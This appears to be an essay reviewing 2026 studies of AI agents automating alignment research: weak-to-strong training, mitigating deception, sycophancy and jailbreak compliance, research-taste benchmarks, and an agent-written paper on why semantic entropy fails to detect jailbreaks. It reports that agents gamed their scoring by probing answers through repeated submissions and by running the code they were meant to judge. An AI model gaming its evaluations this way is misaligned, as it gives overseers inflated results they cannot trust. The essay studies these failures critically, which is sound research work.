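People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, turned this worry into a scored task. Their agents had to train a language model with 4 billion parameters using only labels from a much weaker model with 0.5 billion. In the main version, the labels said which of two chatbot replies was better. The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

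gap recovered = (result with the method − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, shared their findings, and reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000.

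This comparison can't show that the agents were more original than people, because the two people were tuning old methods rather than trying to invent new ones. The 0.97 also somewhat overstates the agents' performance. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and got a score back each time, so in effect they chose their methods on the test data. The best method carried over to separate datasets on mathematics and coding. But when the team tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. The team suspects that its own implementation was partly responsible.

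Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail:

| Method | Gap recovered | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Looks inside the strong model for a pattern that separates true from false, uses it to choose training examples, then improves the model through small random changes |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Estimates when the weak model's labels are likely to be wrong and corrects them |
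| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the strong model groups them |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Trains on the weak model's most confident labels, then on all of them |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Trusts labels less when the model learns little from the example |

Most of these methods look like recombinations or extensions of existing ones. The human baselines already included training on all the weak labels and training on the confident ones, and the MDL curriculum does one after the other. For decades, statisticians have used expectation–maximisation, the algorithm behind the EM posterior, to correct unreliable labels.

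Wen and colleagues single out overlap density as "alien", their word for ideas that people would not have considered. But Shin, Cooper and Sala had introduced a measure with the same name in 2024, in a paper on when weak models can successfully teach strong ones. They were looking for examples that contain both a pattern the weak model can learn and one that only the strong model can, so the agent's formula isn't simply a copy of theirs. Still, the shared name would be the obvious place to start checking for earlier versions, and Wen and colleagues report no such search for any of the winning methods.

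Some of the variety also came from the human researchers, who gave each agent a different, loosely worded direction to start from. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the model learn from its own answers, and ended with a lower score.

The agents found inventive ways to exploit the scoring. Some worked out correct answers by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score rose. On the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, so an idea can surprise experts without being useful.

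### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (the web version of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). They had agents work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of the literature, proposed training methods and tested them for up to 48 hours.

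A method's score on each test is the fraction it closes of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five tests, which falls below the ordinary average when progress is uneven. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.37 but a geometric mean of 0.29. If a method makes no progress on one test, its geometric mean is zero.

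For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average.

The people couldn't test or revise their ideas, though, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts per failure. This matters a lot with this score, because an idea that helps on two tests but not on a third scores zero, and an agent can revise the idea to help on the third in its next attempt. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and kept the model's general abilities intact. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct and say that frontier-lab researchers might have had better ideas.

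The improvements seem real. The top methods worked on a test that the agents had never seen, and the selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did well in nearly all of the audits in which another model generates situations to provoke bad behaviour. However, scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by up to 12 points, though each drop was within the margin of error that the study allowed.

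### Known mechanisms with new parts

For each failure, the agents mostly used one family of methods, usually one that already dominated the literature. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on a technique from 2023. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, an established way of training a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues call this concentration on one family a "method monoculture".

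Giving agents different starting ideas didn't keep their methods varied. In one experiment on jailbreaks, each of five agents began with a different human idea. The researchers measured variety in bits, where 0 means that every recent method belongs to the same family and 3 means that all eight families are equally common. Variety started at 1.9 bits, but within about 20 methods it was no higher than in teams that started with one shared idea. By the second half of the run, variety was near 0.4 bits, about the same as if 92% of the methods came from one family and 8% from another.

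The agents' winning idea for deception is a sensible refinement of a known method, as is the best human idea. The target model states a fact correctly when asked plainly but contradicts it under pressure, such as the offer of a tip for a pleasing answer. Both ideas train the model to give its plain answer under pressure too, and both write-ups trace this approach to the same published paper, though the agent's write-up gives the wrong title and year. The agent added pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. These pairs teach the model to respond to whether the statement is true, rather than simply contradict whatever anyone adds to a question.

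Unlike Wen's team, Chen and colleagues checked for novelty. Three Claude models searched the web for earlier work and rated the novelty of ideas from 1 to 100. The agents' winning methods scored 39 for sycophancy and 42 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for human ideas. Under the study's scoring guide, methods scoring 41 or higher are partly new, so all four scores are near the threshold. By this measure, the agents were about as original as the people, but neither group was very original. The judges came from the same model family as the agents, and nobody compared their ratings with those of experts.

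The team then repeated the search on those two failures with a filter that accepted only methods a judge rated above 60 for surprise. The winners' novelty scores rose to 64 and 66. Some of that rise is automatic, since the filter's judge was also one of the three raters, and an agent could resubmit rejected proposals without limit until one passed. On the scored tests, the filtered runs did at least as well as the others. In the audits, the more novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary winner, but the one for sycophancy was worse than the ordinary winner and barely better than no training. With one run for each failure, these results show only that asking for novelty can lead to a better or a worse method.

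### Judging which research is worth doing

Where no test exists, somebody has to judge which ideas are worth trying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures whether models can make that judgment as experienced people do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, with strong confidence, scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale.

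The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another person would do so 77% of the time. For this estimate, they took a score for each proposal from a researcher who hadn't discussed it with the first one, and checked which proposal scored higher. Agreement was 83% in the 50 pairs where one other person had scored both proposals. But these are the clearest cases. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely above chance.

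With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and every model except Fable 5 was within the range that guessing could produce. The results were weak partly because models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that in *TASTE* the people had only about ten minutes per proposal and the model couldn't search the web, so neither had a fair chance to form a considered opinion.

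Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. But greater general ability may not be enough, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents but scored near chance. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) found similar rates in general machine learning, where eight models chose the same next step as a paper's authors in 45.0% to 67.5% of 80 comparisons.

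TASTE tests research judgement, and its results provide little evidence about novelty. The scoring form had no item for novelty, and a researcher could reasonably prefer an old idea that works to a new one that probably won't. Novelty came up mainly as a source of disagreement. In 21% of the disagreements, the researchers weighed or combined importance, novelty and ease differently, and in 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. Since a model wrote every proposal, the benchmark also can't show whether people's proposals are more original.

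*rTaste* comes closer to measuring both, though it covers language processing in general and its judges are also models. Six models proposed 415 small experiments based on seven recent papers, and other agents ran them. The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. However, the papers were at most about two months old, so even an obvious follow-up was probably unpublished and could count as new. Only 73 of the 194 also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious.

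The agents also ranked their own proposed experiments before anyone ran them. An agent's top-ranked experiment was more likely than a random pick to be the one the judges valued most, but there was no evidence that it did better than the experiment the agent had written down first. So the agents can produce worthwhile experiments, but the study gives little reason to let them decide which ones to run.

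More unusual ideas aren't necessarily better. In *IdeaTaste*, experts gave their lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas didn't appear in any of the human papers used for comparison. Those ideas were mostly weak and don't seem to have been opportunities that people had overlooked.

### One accepted paper and three failures

AI agents have also developed an alignment idea into an accepted paper. "The Consistency Confound" was a borderline acceptance at Agents4Science, a conference for papers written mainly by AI. Its human team describes the project in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. Six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro generated and planned the research, and Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the paper.

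The idea was to detect jailbreaks with semantic entropy, an existing method for spotting when a model is making things up. It involves asking the model the same question several times and measuring how much the answers differ in meaning. The agents expected jailbreak prompts to produce inconsistent answers, but the method worked badly, so they switched to studying why. A well-aligned model refuses a dangerous request in almost the same words every time. Semantic entropy therefore classifies the request as safe, and the detector gets worse as the model's training improves.

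The proposal applied a familiar method to a new problem. The explanation is more interesting because it came out of a failed experiment and points to a problem with a whole type of detector. A human reviewer called it "a clear and reproducible failure mode". But the team chose the idea, steered the agents during the experiments and toned down exaggerated claims in the draft. Other drafts made claims such as "first ever comprehensive assessment" for results that weren't statistically valid.

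The team selected four ideas for the agents to carry out, and three failed. The failed projects required the agents to train complicated models or coordinate several agents, while the successful one mostly required sampling and analysing answers. In one failed project, the agent was supposed to build a planner that learns by searching through possible futures. When the training runs timed out, it kept simplifying the design until it had a basic version of a standard method. In another, a mistake in building the comparison model led the agent to abandon the main contribution. Checking the original proposals for novelty would not have caught either problem, because the agent dropped the new part only after running into difficulties.

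### Is a better score enough?

Wen and colleagues make a good case that progress on scored problems is worth having even if the methods aren't new. A technique that makes a model less deceptive is just as useful if it is already known. Giving well-specified problems to agents would also leave researchers more time for the vaguer ones that need human judgement, and Chen and colleagues' agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the human participants. In an early trial, agents using Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 to a safety score of 65%, not far below the released model's 72%.

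But this depends heavily on the tests. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on a single test for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, the winning method closed 70.9% of the distance to a perfect score. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model got worse. Using several tests at once helps, but someone still has to know which problems to test for.

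Kirgis and colleagues group the weak-to-strong study with other tasks that a program can score, and argue that agents can't reach good hypotheses, or learn when to abandon a bad one, just by raising a score. Their shadow evaluations support this, since the agents handled the engineering but not the research questions. One of those questions was close to alignment research. Chen and colleagues also warn that their own results may not extend to open-ended research. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers could be dangerous in open-ended work because people may not notice the agents' mistakes.

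Wen and colleagues suggest that good judgement may matter less than it seems, because agents could try many different directions and keep whatever works. That is plausible when a test can show what works. Without one, somebody has to interpret every result, and TASTE suggests that models aren't yet good even at choosing between proposals, which is the first step. For now, success on scored tasks is good evidence that agents can reduce failures that people have already described, but weak evidence that they could find new ones.

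Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict the failures of each new generation of AI systems using only what people knew about the previous one. Researchers could then check its predictions against the failures that later appeared. If the model described a failure before anyone else had, the date of the prediction would help show that the idea was new.
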